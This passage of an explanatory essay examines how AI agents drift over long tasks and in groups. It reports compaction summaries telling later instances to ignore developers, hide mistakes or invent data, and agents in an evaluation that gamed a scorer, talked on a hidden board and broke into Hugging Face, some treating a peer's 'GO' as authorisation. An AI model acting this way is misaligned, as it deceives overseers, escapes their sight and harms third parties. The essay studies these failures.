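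A model usually writes the summaries itself, so it can also add instructions that nobody gave. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes two such cases that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries. In one of them, it told the copy of the model that would continue from the summary to ignore the developer's messages. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes an unreleased model's instruction to itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. This may be the same case or another from the same set of reports. OpenAI described the behaviour in the 27 summaries as extremely rare, and saw no obvious reward in training that would explain it.

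In the other case, some of the summaries GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training included instructions for the next instance to hide mistakes from the user. One agent that had failed to find historical data proposed making up plausible values and admitting this only if the user asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

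Small rates like these can add up over a long task. If each summary independently had the same risk of containing such a note, a task with ten summaries would contain at least one about 20% of the time at the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 3% of the time at the rate for Astra. The figures for deployed models may be quite different, because both rates come from training and the notes may cluster in particular kinds of task, which would reduce the share of tasks affected.

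In the email case, unlike the others, the summary kept the task and added no stray instruction. The agent may have gone off task because even an accurate summary removes most of the text that had kept it on task. A few sentences about a fitness document may constrain the next step less than a long history of work on it. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent many times from the same point, sometimes with the summary and sometimes with the full history, and comparing how often it went off task.

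### How output feeds back

Whatever started the behaviour, the agent's own output helped to sustain it, because the context does not separate established facts from the model's guesses. Once the agent had written that a colleague must have rebuilt the environment, that assumption was available at every later step. By the time it looked up the original request, its context also contained its search for the missing script and its plan to replace that script, and it treated the request as the inconsistent part.

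Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot follows a good reply with a bad one 2% of the time, but follows a bad reply with another bad one 90% of the time. About a third of conversations that start with a good reply will contain at least one bad reply within the next 20. Bad stretches will last ten replies on average, and in the long run one reply in six will be bad, compared with one in 50 if earlier replies had no influence. A tester who looked only at opening replies would find the 2% rate and badly underestimate how often users see bad replies in long conversations.

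Feedback can also keep a conversation on course, for example when a user points out an error and the correction stays in the context. A long conversation can gradually draw a model away from its usual assistant persona. None of this requires a tipping point. In the example above, each switch happens at random, so nobody could predict which reply would be the first bad one.

### A formula for the moment of tipping

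*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the switch can often be calculated from the conversation so far. It builds on the formula for a single response that Johnson and Huo published in 2025. The title compares the vectors for different words, which cluster and then separate as they pass through a model's layers, to animal groups that merge and split.

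The theory uses three vectors, which are lists of numbers taken from the model's activations in a late layer. *C* is the average for the conversation so far. *B* is the average for a set of desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and *D* is the average for a set of undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". Johnson and Huo compare vectors by their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, and when they are longer.

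The first quantity to calculate is

*x* = *C*·(*D* − *B*).

If *x* is positive, the conversation matches the undesirable content better than the desirable content, and the next output is undesirable. If *x* is negative, desirable output comes first, but it may not last. Each desirable sentence joins the context and changes the balance. If desirable content has a larger dot product with *D* than with itself, every desirable sentence brings the undesirable content closer to winning. This can happen even though *B* points in exactly its own direction, because *D* may be a longer vector. The output then tips after about *n*\* desirable sentences, where

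*n*\* = [*C*·(*D* − *B*) / *B*·(*B* − *D*)] × exp(*B*·(*C* − *B*)).

The top of the fraction measures the lead desirable content has at the start, and the bottom measures how much of that lead each desirable sentence uses up. Both are negative in this case, so the fraction is positive. The exponential adjusts for attention by giving the weight the model places on the original conversation relative to the weight it places on each new desirable sentence.

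As an invented example, let *B* = (1, 0), *D* = (1.2, 0.5) and *C* = (1, −2). Then *D* − *B* is (0.2, 0.5), and *x* is 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.8, so desirable output comes first. The bottom of the fraction is −0.2, so the fraction is 4. The exponential is 1 because *C* and *B* have the same dot product with *B*, and the model therefore gives them equal attention. This gives *n*\* = 4.

| Desirable sentences so far | Lead of undesirable content |
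|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.2 |

Each sentence shifts the balance between desirable and undesirable content by the same 0.2, but a reader sees only desirable output until the two are equal after the fourth sentence. The next shift favours undesirable content, which reinforces itself once it appears.

If the conversation is *C* = (1, 0.5), *x* is 0.45, so the output is undesirable from the start. If *C* stays at (1, −2) and *D* becomes (0.9, 0.5), each desirable sentence adds 0.1 to the desirable side's lead, and the output never tips. The exponential matters when the conversation gets more attention. With *C* = (2, −2) and the original *B* and *D*, desirable content starts with a smaller lead of 0.6, but the original conversation gets about 2.7 times as much weight as each new sentence. This moves the tipping point from four sentences to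 just over eight.

The theory has consequences that users could notice. Words such as "please" have little to do with either kind of content, so their dot products with *B* and *D* should be close to zero. Johnson and Huo therefore concluded in their 2025 paper that politeness should make almost no difference to when a model tips. Relevant content should matter much more. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* reports that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, could switch between a good and a bad answer to a question about vaccines depending on earlier questions about the shape of the Earth.

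### How well the formula predicts

Johnson and Huo first tracked how the competition develops inside Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", *x* was close to zero in the early layers and slightly negative, which favours the correct answer. It then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size by the last layer. Across three disputed questions, *x* grew to between 327 and 405 times its early size, compared with 25 times for a question about the capital of France. They conclude that the model builds up the preference as it processes the text, and that the words alone do not contain it. The multiples exaggerate the effect somewhat, because almost any later value looks large next to a starting value near zero. The comparison with the France question is more informative, but that question was the only control.

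The next test was whether the formula could tell immediate from delayed tipping. Each of seven models, with between 124 million and 12 billion weights, was asked three loaded questions, about the shape of the Earth, vaccines and hurting people. The formula gave the right answer in 19 of the 21 cases. Guessing by coin toss would do that well about once in 9,000 attempts.

Coin-tossing is too easy a standard, though, because most of the cases tipped immediately. In an earlier version of this test, on six of the models, always guessing "immediate" was right in 13 of 18 cases, while the formula was right in 16. A method that is right 72% of the time, like that guess, would get at least 16 right by luck about 9% of the time. This calculation also treats the 18 cases as independent, although they came from only three questions and some of the models are closely related. The formula may well be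 better than guessing, but this test can't show that with much confidence.

The test also provides little evidence about whether *n*\* is the right number of sentences. It checks only whether the bad output comes at once or later, and in the earlier version only five of the 18 cases were not immediate. The vectors add uncertainty too. Johnson and Huo used six phrases to define each kind of content. When they recalculated the results with different random selections from those phrases, the ranges for many individual cases included zero, so it was unclear which side had the lead in those cases.

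The formula describes a simplified form of attention, so Johnson and Huo also tested whether the rest of a model's machinery would cancel the effect. They put vectors from a toy example through 50 versions of one complete language model layer, with partly random weights. All 50 tipped within 12 steps, 40 of them at step five, one step later than the formula gives. This is reasonable evidence that the added machinery need not remove a tipping point. It does not show how common tipping points are, because the researchers started from an example that tips.

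Results from seven older models, small enough to run on modest hardware, are also weak evidence about current commercial models, which have far more weights and much more alignment training. Outsiders usually cannot read commercial models' activations, which they would need to calculate *C*, *B* and *D*. Johnson and Huo instead compare their theory with the pattern of harmful replies in studies of commercial models, including a study of ten chatbots and violent attacks. Even if that pattern fits their theory, it may fit other explanations just as well.

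### Evidence from harmful conversations

The largest test uses real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human–LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and colleagues at Stanford collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm and labelled the messages by content. Johnson and Huo used those labels to mark messages as undesirable, then analysed 207,443 chatbot replies in 3,278 conversations to find what predicted that the next reply would be undesirable.

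The share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 4.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% chance to about 34%. An undesirable message from the user just before had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had almost no effect, with an odds ratio of 1.04 and a margin of error that included 1 (no effect).

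Johnson and Huo argue that only their kind of theory fits this pattern. If models just performed worse in long conversations, length should have mattered. If models reacted only to the latest message, that message should have mattered most. Johnson and Huo also reject the idea that conversations merely stick to a subject, arguing that the earlier share and the user's latest message would then have had similar ratios.

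This argument may not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that some subjects lead to more undesirable replies than others. Suppose half of all conversations concern harmless subjects and have undesirable replies 10% of the time, the other half concern fraught subjects and have them 60% of the time, and no reply influences the next. If 12 of the first 20 replies in a conversation are undesirable, the subject is almost certainly fraught, and the chance that the next reply is undesirable is close to 60%. The earlier share of undesirable replies would therefore predict the next reply well without any feedback, while the conversation's length would not predict it at all. The user's latest message would also predict it less well than the earlier share, since one message reveals less about the subject than 20 replies do. The ranking of the three odds ratios also depends partly on the scale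 of each measure, because a share, a yes-or-no event and a length have no common unit.

Another of their tests deals with this problem better. They shuffled the turns within each conversation 100 times, which left its share of undesirable replies unchanged. Undesirable replies clustered more in the real order than in any of the shuffled ones. This suggests that the clustering isn't only due to some conversations being worse than others. The clustering was modest, with a correlation between neighbouring replies of 0.09 in the real order and −0.07 on average after shuffling. A conversation that moved from a harmless subject to a fraught one halfway through would also produce clusters.

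Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression uses labels for messages and does not directly test the geometry in the formula. The regression supports the general idea that undesirable content tends to persist, but it cannot show that dot products cause this. The sample consists of people who had already reported harm, so it also cannot show how common such conversations are among ordinary users or whether the same predictors would apply to them.

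They also present the result as confirming predictions they had published in April 2025, eleven months before the Stanford data appeared. But the main text of the 2025 paper deals with a single response from one attention head and does not include the predictions about whole conversations that the later paper tests. If it did, the confirmation would be impressive, because the theory could not have been adjusted to fit data that nobody had released.

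### Getting lost over many turns

Models can also go wrong in long conversations that contain nothing harmful. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per message. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss disappeared when they put all the pieces into one message, so splitting and rewording the text was not the main problem.

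Repeated runs of each task tested whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. Their best results were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. Given the same information, a model could do a task well on one attempt and badly on another. Making the choice of tokens less random did little to help.

The conversations suggest that this happened because the models often guessed at details the user had not yet given, offered a full solution too early and kept building on it after later messages had shown it to be wrong. This is the same feedback as in the email case, but the mistake is ordinary rather than alarming. A small random difference in an early message can determine whether a model makes the wrong guess, and the guess then affects everything that follows. The result looks like a sudden failure to a user who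 has previously seen the model do the same kind of task well.

Splitting a task into just two messages lowered performance in the models the team tested this way. This agrees with Johnson and Huo's finding that length alone matters little, although the two studies measure different kinds of failure. The content of earlier messages seems to matter more than their number. The 39% figure should not be applied to current systems, because it comes from tests of models from 2025 or earlier with a simulated user, which may be less helpful than a real one.

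Laban and colleagues suggest that when a conversation goes wrong, users put all their requirements into one message and start a new conversation. This removes the model's wrong guesses from the context but keeps the information it needs. Automatic compaction is similar, but it can make things worse when the summary keeps the guesses or drops the requirements.

Agents add to the problem because they may work for hours without anyone reading what they have written. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company let some staff use. The model's persistence helped it with difficult, open-ended problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and the tests before deployment had missed some of its failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows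 an agent's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

Following the whole sequence of steps matters because a single step can look harmless. An agent that searches for a script, finds nothing and writes a replacement is doing what a programmer might do. In the email case, the search itself was a sign of trouble, but only someone who knew the user had asked for a document about fitness could have recognised it.

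## Why do systems that behave well alone go wrong together?

An agent that works alone can go off course because it keeps reading its own earlier output. In a group, each agent also reads what the others have written, so a mistake can spread from one agent's context to another's. Tests of a single system can miss group failures that happen because agents imitate one another, because automated systems react to each other faster than people can step in, or because many services run on one model and share its faults.

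### How imitation can trap a group

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly language models follow a majority. They tested nine models: Llama 3.1, two sizes of Gemma 3, four versions of Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. A typical simulated group had 50 agents, all copies of one model, each supporting one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked it which opinion to support. The agents had no memory, not even of their own last answer, and nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement.

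The state of the group is a number *m*, the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. It is +1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone supports B. Across 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose A nearly always fitted the same curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to +1, so *P* runs from 0 to 1. The number *h* is the agent's own bias. If *h* is 0.2, the agent prefers A, and B needs a lead of 20 percentage points (60% to 40%) before the agent is equally likely to choose either. *β* measures how strongly the agent conforms. When *β* is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when it is high, a small majority is enough to decide the agent's answer.

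Majorities reinforce themselves under this rule, because each agent that joins B makes the next one more likely to do the same. If conformity is strong and the bias is weak, a group can remain on the side its members would not have chosen from an even start. This requires *β* to be above 1 and

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) arctanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. The right-hand side is about 0.27 when *β* is 2 and 0.43 when *β* is 3, so stronger conformity can trap a group against a stronger bias.

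This condition held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with the larger Gemma model, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5 mini. The team checked the condition by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side they were biased against. Groups that met the condition tended to stay on that side, and the others returned to their preferred side.

### Why the group does not recover

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that always supported B, and later removed them. In one experiment, they added 35 stubborn agents supporting "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary agents that normally favoured "gender self-identification". The ordinary agents switched and did not switch back after the stubborn ones were removed. In another, the team used 225 stubborn agents, 82% of the total, to push 50 ordinary agents away from renewable energy, but the ordinary agents returned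 to their original opinion once the stubborn ones were removed.

The same equation explains both results. If there are *z* stubborn agents for every ordinary one, the ordinary agents respond to the balance of the whole crowd, which is (*m* − *z*)/(1 + *z*). The table shows results for 50 ordinary agents, using *β* = 3 and *h* = 0.2 as illustrative values.

| Stubborn agents supporting B | Ordinary agents supporting B, on average | Ordinary agents supporting B after the stubborn ones leave |
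|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 27 | 5 | 0 |
| 35 | 50 | 50 |

The majority for A survives, with a few ordinary agents wavering, until the number of stubborn agents rises just above 28. Past that tipping point, the majority can't last, even though the stubborn agents are still a minority.

Once the stubborn agents have left, each ordinary agent sees 49 others supporting B and has less than a 1% chance of choosing A. An agent that does choose A will probably return to B the next time the software asks it. About 18 of the 50 would have to support A at the same moment for the group to switch back to A, which is very unlikely. The group stays with B even though no agent remembers the stubborn ones, because each agent responds to the opinions the others hold now. With a bias of 0.5 instead of 0.2, an agent facing unanimous support for B would choose A about 5% of the time. This is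 enough for dissent to build up and the group to recover, as it did on renewable energy.

In experiments that gradually changed the number of stubborn agents and the side they took, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted values. In some cases, an adversarial share below 10% was enough to tip the group. Because each agent responds to the opinions it sees, an attacker might achieve the same effect with even fewer real agents by posting more often than everyone else or inventing a list of peers.

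### What these groups leave out

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split. This is a weaker definition than the usual one, which requires a target set in advance. Some of the pairs of options they tested, such as cats and dogs, have no right answer, and on political questions a model's bias may not match what its developer or users want. The experiment shows that a group can override a model's own preference, which would matter most when that preference is the safe one.

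The agents also had only the list of opinions to work from. They gave no reasons, could not check facts, and had their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. The S-shaped curve remained across five versions of the prompt, but *β* and *h* shifted enough to move some pairs into or out of the range where a group can get stuck.

Agents that exchange reasons can correct one another. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, which exchanged short messages over eight rounds. Each message gave a position and one reason for it. On mathematical problems with two possible answers, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. In the equation fitted to the data, agents with the correct answer influenced their neighbours more strongly than agents with the wrong one. On political statements,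 which had no checkable answer, left-leaning majorities became right-leaning more often than the reverse. Interaction therefore seems to help when agents can recognise a good argument, and may otherwise amplify a bias they share.

In an earlier experiment on committed minorities, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name. The agents remembered their recent encounters. They developed a shared convention without anyone setting it, and a large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn it. The size of the minority needed varied greatly between models. These agents had a good reason to conform because they were rewarded for matching, whereas the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment followed the majority without such a reward. Together, the two studies suggest that tipping does not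 depend on one particular set-up.

One agent can also change another when there is no majority to follow. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) linked two identical copies of GPT-2 so that one sent messages and the other received them. Their software labelled each output as a failure, as type D (a category defined in its code), or as other text. Alone, each copy produced type D about 4% of the time. When they were linked, the receiver's rate rose to about 25%, while the sender's stayed near 4%. When each copy received the other's messages, both rates were high.

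Recorded messages from a third copy worked as well as live ones, so the effect did not depend on a two-way exchange. Giving the listener more of its own past output had much less effect. The order of the messages also mattered. In one example, the listener gave mostly harmful answers to five prewritten questions. When Li and colleagues reversed the order, it defended vaccines and answered the later questions about hurting people with "Yes" once and then "No" repeatedly.

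The version of GPT-2 in this study has 124 million weights and no alignment training. With a model this small, researchers can repeat a conversation many times and change one thing at a time. The experiments show that contact alone can produce behaviour neither copy shows in isolation. They can't show how often this happens among current agents, or whether alignment training would prevent it. Category D is a working label applied by software, so the rise to 25% does not measure how often harm occurs.

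Real populations of agents are already large. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed eight months of activity on Moltbook, a social network where about 185,000 AI agents had posted or commented. Attention faded with time and concentrated on a few posts, much as it does among people. The study did not look for tipping points. In most discussions, agents replied to the original post rather than building long exchanges, so they may have influenced one another less than the agents in the simulations did.

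### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation of their ability to attack software. OpenAI had not turned on all the safeguards it uses for customers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe what happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

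The agents took a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system. OpenAI's technical report says that agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May. Staff rebuilt the system after an outage in early July, which erased the earlier messages, but the agents soon found another way to communicate.

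On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an experimental research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

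The agents began working together on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold useful clues, and on 11 July one found a way to read files on its servers. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand. They gained control of parts of the company's systems and obtained some private data. Early the next day, many of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face had shut out the rest by 13 July.

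### Conformity, task pressure or orders?

Task pressure clearly played a part. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. METR reports that many tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not reveal the code. The agents rarely gave up. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so they are not a clean example of agents that behave well alone.

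A shared mistake kept the agents under pressure. They had worked out how to get their codes by cheating, but they read in the test's published paper that a scorer would also check how they had found the codes. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the codes and finished. Instead, they warned one another on the board that a code alone might not be enough, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

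Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test, which pressure to pass does not explain. METR describes agents that volunteered to damage their own test targets so that the group could learn from the result. Others looked for agents that had little time left and tried to recruit them for such experiments. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of an agent that considered helping a peer even though "our task doesn't benefit". This suggests that some agents had adopted the group's goal as their own.

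Agents also set aside their doubts in their recorded reasoning. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution, which looks like an effect of task pressure. Another recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

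When an agent treats a peer's message as permission, its behaviour is closer to obedience than to following a majority. OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work to other agents, and it believes this training led to the unauthorised communication. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that METR could trace back to it.

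The rapid growth of the attack is not strong evidence of conformity. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them confirmed that the method worked. This could have happened because agents copied the majority, or because each read the same news and reached the same conclusion. Some agents saw the same board and refused to take part, including one that concluded the attack was "clearly unethical".

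The most plausible account is that impossible tasks drew agents to the board, and that requests, orders and the example of others turned many separate attempts to cheat into a joint attack. The evidence does not show how much each factor contributed. METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had found the board, so the investigators had no comparison group of similar agents without it. They also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the reading. They warn that these copies often made errors and tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view.

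To separate the causes experimentally, researchers could give agents either solvable or impossible tasks, tell all of them about the same way to cheat, and vary how many peers appeared to be using it. If the number of peers made no difference once the agents knew the method, conformity would not be the explanation. Adding a direct order in some runs would show how much obedience matters.

### When automated systems react to each other

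Automated systems can also fail together without imitating one another or sharing a goal. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

They traced the sharpest part of the fall to an investment firm's automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already volatile market. Futures are agreements to buy or sell at a later date, and these tracked the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

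High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but soon began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster when volume surged. The futures price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. It began to recover after an automatic five-second trading halt.

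This feedback can have a tipping point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads other programs to trade *k* contracts in the next minute, and ignore all other trading. The program then sells 9% of that volume, so its sales are multiplied by 0.09*k* every minute. If *k* is 8, sales of 1,000 contracts a minute fall to about 37 after ten minutes. If *k* is 14, they rise to about 10,000. Sales start to grow instead of shrink once *k* passes about 11, even though the selling program has not changed.

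The actual crash had more causes than this. Many traders withdrew when prices began to move, and some individual shares briefly traded for a cent or for $100,000. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the fall. The official findings had not mentioned him, but they show how a program can follow its instructions exactly and still cause damage because those instructions do not account for how other programs will respond.

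The 2010 programs followed fixed rules, whereas language model agents can change their plans, so nobody should expect the same pattern of trades. But machines still act faster than people. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the active agents joined the attack within hours. An OpenAI security alert started the investigation that uncovered it on 19 July, eight days later. OpenAI says it had not switched on its monitoring of agents' reasoning for this evaluation, and that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

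### One fault in many services

If many services run on the same model, they can fail together without communicating. Suppose 100 services each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one service fails each day, and users can switch to another. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, no service fails on 99 days out of 100, and every service fails on the other. The average number of failures is the same, but the services sharing a model can look dependable for months before they all fail at once. The GPT-4o update had this kind of reach, changing a great many conversations within two days.

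The mistaken belief about ExploitGym's scorer shows how shared faults and communication can combine. Nearly all the agents came from one model and had similar tasks, so they were likely to misread the situation in similar ways. On the board, each agent then saw others appear to confirm the mistake. METR noticed that agents often immediately understood very terse messages from one another, and suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models. Such similarity would make cooperation easier, but it would also make agreement between agents poor evidence that a claim was true.

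Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

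Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or a basic design. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Better models make fewer mistakes, so shared errors may become rarer but harder for a second model to catch. The study used leaderboard questions with fixed answers, so it does not show whether models acting as agents also start to misbehave under the same conditions.

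### How much diversity helps

One response is to build groups of agents that differ from one another. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, go further and recommend a population of competing agents with different, partly misaligned goals, so that none can dominate. They argue that the chance of every agent becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

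Extra agents make a joint failure much less likely only if the agents fail independently. If five agents each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all five will fail together once in 100,000 occasions. If half of each agent's failures come from a fault they all share, they will fail together about once in 20. Adding more agents with the same fault would hardly lower that rate.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues set up debates between models including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama and Grok, in which a human or another AI tried to change the models' positions. They report that open models varied more in their behaviour than commercial ones, whose safeguards probably limited their range. This is not evidence that a varied group causes less harm, though more varied opinions may be useful in a debate. An agent with an unusual goal might also add a new kind of failure.

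De Marzo and colleagues' equation gives a more specific reason to expect diversity to help. If every agent in a group has *β* = 3 and a bias of 0.4 towards A, a group pushed to B stays there. If half the agents instead have a bias of 0.2 and the other half 0.6, the average is unchanged, but the group returns to A by itself. The more strongly biased half starts to return first, which weakens the majority for B until the rest follow.

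The benefit depends on the biases being different enough. De Marzo and colleagues compared their nine models and found that most pairs were biased in the same direction, especially models from the same family. A shared bias towards a safe choice would help a group resist an attack, but a shared bias towards a harmful one would leave no agent to pull the group back. The team ran each simulation with copies of a single model, so it did not test whether mixing models raises the number of stubborn agents needed to tip a group.

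El and colleagues ran mixed groups, with 32 agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their equation predicted an agent's next opinion with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, and it worked similarly well for both models. Groups that mixed two developers' models therefore still followed the same general pattern of social influence. However, the test did not measure whether mixing models made the groups harder to push into a bad state.

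Disagreement did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents objected on the message board, a few even took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data, and others left. In the simulations, a dissenting agent stays on the list that everyone else sees, so its dissent keeps influencing the others. An agent that left the message board without posting had no such effect, and later arrivals would have seen mostly messages from those who had stayed.

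## Why does testing before release miss these events?

Developers test models on far fewer queries than the models receive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a test set typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A fault too rare to show up in testing can therefore still appear daily after release. Tests also differ from real use in ways that running more of them won't fix, and models are getting better at telling when they are being tested.

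### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a fault has the same chance *p* of appearing in each use, independently of all other uses. A developer who runs *n* tests will then see no fault with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault at least once, the developer would need about three million tests, compared with the 10,000 in the earlier example.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

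| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

After 10,000 clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the fault, since a service might tolerate 3,000 clumsy replies a day but not 3,000 deleted inboxes. Agents that work for hours are also expensive to test in large numbers, and after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

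### Why real tests are weaker evidence

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and makes 100 versions of each by changing names and details. If every version of a scenario gives the same result, the 10,000 tests provide only as much information as 100. If there are no failures, the true failure rate could then be up to 3%, rather than 0.03%. Most test sets probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

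Test runs are less likely to be independent when agents can influence one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. For failures that spread between agents, that evaluation was closer to one test of a group than to tens of thousands of separate tests, so even if all of those agents had behaved well, another group might not have.

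The tests may also leave out the conditions that cause the fault. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of tasks long enough to trigger compaction, and 1% of real tasks are that long. It will fail in one real task out of 1,000, but no number of short tests will reveal this. Similarly, Summer Yue's agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox before it deleted emails from her much larger real one. Based on its internal trial of a long-running model, OpenAI also warned that tests designed for models that work briefly can miss what happens over longer periods.

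Tests that use difficult prompts can instead overestimate how often a model fails. Testers choose these prompts because they are likely to cause trouble, so a model may fail on them far more often than it does in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI conclude in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most tests offer limited evidence about how often a model will misbehave after release, because the tests cover too little, don't represent real use, and are generally recognisable as tests.

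### Estimating the rate of a failure that no test has shown

Recording only whether each test passed discards useful information, much as all-or-nothing scoring does. A model may answer two queries safely even though one had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a five-step method to measure these chances and forecast from the highest ones what will happen with many more queries.

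1. Collect test queries of the same kind as those the deployed model will receive.
2. For each query, measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour in question. One way is to generate many answers and count. If the behaviour is a specific answer, researchers can calculate its probability directly from the model's scores for each token.
3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
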